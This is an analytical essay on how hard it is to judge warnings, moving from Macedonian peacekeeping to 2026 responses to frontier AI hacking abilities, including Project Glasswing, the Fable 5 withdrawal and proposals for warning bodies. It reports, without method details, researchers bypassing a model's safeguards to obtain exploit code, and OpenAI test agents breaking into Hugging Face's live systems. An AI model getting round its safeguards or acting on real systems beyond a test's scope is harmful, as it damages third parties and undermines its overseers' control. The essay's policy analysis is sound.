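Macedonia shows how hard it is to tell whether peacekeepers prevented a war or no war was coming. In December 1992, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council approved peacekeepers for Macedonia, where no fighting had begun. The country stayed at peace until the force left in 1999, and an armed rebellion broke out two years later. The timing suggests that the peacekeepers helped, but the rebellion may be better explained by the war in neighbouring Kosovo, which had meanwhile left fighters and weapons close to the border.

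Forecasters could partly correct for this by recording what governments did after each flag, then comparing countries just above the cutoff with those just below it, which have nearly the same risk but get different treatment. Comparing all the countries that got help with all those that didn't would be less fair. Officials tend to help the worst cases, so help would appear to cause wars. Donors who can't afford to help every borderline country could also choose among them by lottery.

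Either method needs far more cases than state failure provides. If the risk near the cutoff is 3 percent a year and help halves it, researchers would need about 1,500 country-years on each side of the cutoff for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten countries on each side, that would take 150 years. They would do better to study more common events, such as outbreaks of violence in single districts.

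Engineers can check warnings more directly in computer security, because they can confirm that a flaw exists before anyone exploits it. A correct warning therefore still counts as correct after they fix the flaw.

### Three responses to AI warnings in 2026

Companies and the US government made at least three costly decisions in 2026 in response to what they knew or feared about frontier models.

| Response | Trigger | Who acted | Timing | Effect |
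|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April | The company's own tests of hacking ability | Anthropic | Before any general release | Selected organisations had nine weeks to search their code |
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | Three days after release | Public lost access for 19 days; Anthropic added a filter |
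| Delay of pretraining, November | Anthropic's judgement that its security and alignment needed to improve | Anthropic | Before training began | At least six weeks for the company, but an estimated two to three days for dangerous capabilities |

**The April restriction.** Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability before long, and wanted defenders to use the model first. Its programme for them, Project Glasswing, found flaws quickly. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

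Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write repairs fast enough.

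The gap had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells security data. Its count covers only part of the programme because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Anthropic also says it probably misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. Even if many repairs are missing from the record, most of the reported open-source flaws would still be unrepaired.

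The programme also seems to have left out some of the organisations that most needed time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from a US think tank, notes that the partners appeared not to include the main makers of equipment for power grids and water plants. In a 2024 survey of organisations that run such equipment, only 15 percent installed software fixes at least once a month. Software makers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw in their product. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public after 63 days, so a flaw reported on the first day could still have been within the 90-day period.

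Anthropic released Fable 5, the version for general use, on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

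The government acted much faster here than the UN had in Rwanda, but its evidence was weaker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Those models stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but others can easily repeat its tests.

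Officials had some reason for caution. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models, and it released one 18 days later. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, but an outsider could reasonably have wanted more proof. If officials thought a serious attack was even slightly likely, a short withdrawal might have seemed a minor disruption by comparison.

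However, their legal tool was poorly suited to the danger. The order covered only foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to separate them from Americans, American criminals would have remained free to use the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented, partly because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed, S&P Global (2026) reported.

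The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On the published evidence, the warning about the technique itself was close to a false alarm.

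Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each such bypass on how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. A government using these scores would want its own testers to produce them.

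On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement came 25 days after METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Amodei does not present the delay as a response to that finding.

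The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since a company may give up much of its lead without slowing the field by more than a few days.

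Another problem with the estimate is that it measures the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, and postponing them was not the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on the same date.

A waiting period before developers use each new model for AI research would probably gain more time, because it applies again with every model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly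 worse. Both estimates come from one forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

### Who pays for raising the alarm

Anthropic made two of the three decisions itself, and it had most of the relevant evidence. That is a weak basis for a warning system, because the company that sees the danger first also loses most by announcing it. Mueller and Rauh's rule can include this problem. If a company bears the whole cost I of a precaution but only a share s of the damage D that it would prevent with probability e, the precaution is worthwhile to the company when

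p > I / (s × e × D)

In the earlier invented example, withholding a model cost $10 billion and prevented $50 billion of damage, so society benefited if the risk was above 20 percent. A company that would suffer a quarter of the damage would benefit from withholding the model only if the risk was above 80 percent. A company that would suffer a tenth would not benefit at any level of risk, but even it would benefit from installing the $200 million filters once the risk passed 4 percent. Self-interest may therefore be enough to make companies take cheap precautions but not expensive ones.

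Competition makes this worse. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that pressure from rivals keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument against a national pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

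A government that responds harshly can also discourage the next warning. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) imagine a developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model. After the June withdrawal, its executives might hesitate to tell officials. Their silence would be especially harmful because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare than software fixes.

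Companies can also gain from giving a warning, because calling a product dangerously powerful advertises it. The security blog Schneier on Security called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Outsiders therefore have to allow for companies exaggerating a danger as well as keeping quiet about it.

The developer does not always know first, either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

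### Proposals for an independent warning body

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion article by a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, makes the most specific proposal. A council of company engineers and senior intelligence and security officials would meet weekly to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. It would send its assessment to one White House official with the authority to order tests or convene an emergency response. This directly addresses the problem that nobody is responsible for acting and, according to the article, would need no new agency or law.

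Each week, the council would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals and ask what to do if it were true. This is a good way to avoid overlooking something, but it would produce many alarms and no probabilities. After a year of weekly scares, the official might become as inattentive as one who had followed ten flagged countries and seen nothing happen. The assessments would also be classified, so no outsider could do what King and Zeng did and discover that the council's estimates were too high.

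Other proposals are meant to produce evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. IAPS proposes that the government test models' hacking abilities itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and set up a bureau of cyber statistics. The bureau would record whether attacks increase, which forecasters need to know to score any warning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see internal results, as METR did, but a company that can end the arrangement or redact the findings still controls the warning. That is an argument for requiring their access by law.

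The hardest question is how much power such a body should have. Without any power, it could end up like Dallaire, who had a good warning but no permission to act. If it could block releases, it might repeat the June withdrawal, and political connections could matter as much as evidence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews by CAISI, because it has the expertise and companies are more likely to cooperate with it. They worry that intelligence agencies, the most likely alternative, would be too secretive and too inclined to central control. Amodei would let the government block dangerous models under a defined legal process. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputed judgements under any process because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

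Secrecy is already a problem with existing arrangements. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A warning body could keep the details of an attack secret and still publish, some months late if necessary, a dated probability for each warning and what officials did about it. Without such a record, nobody could tell a prevented crisis from a false alarm or judge how good the body's warnings were.
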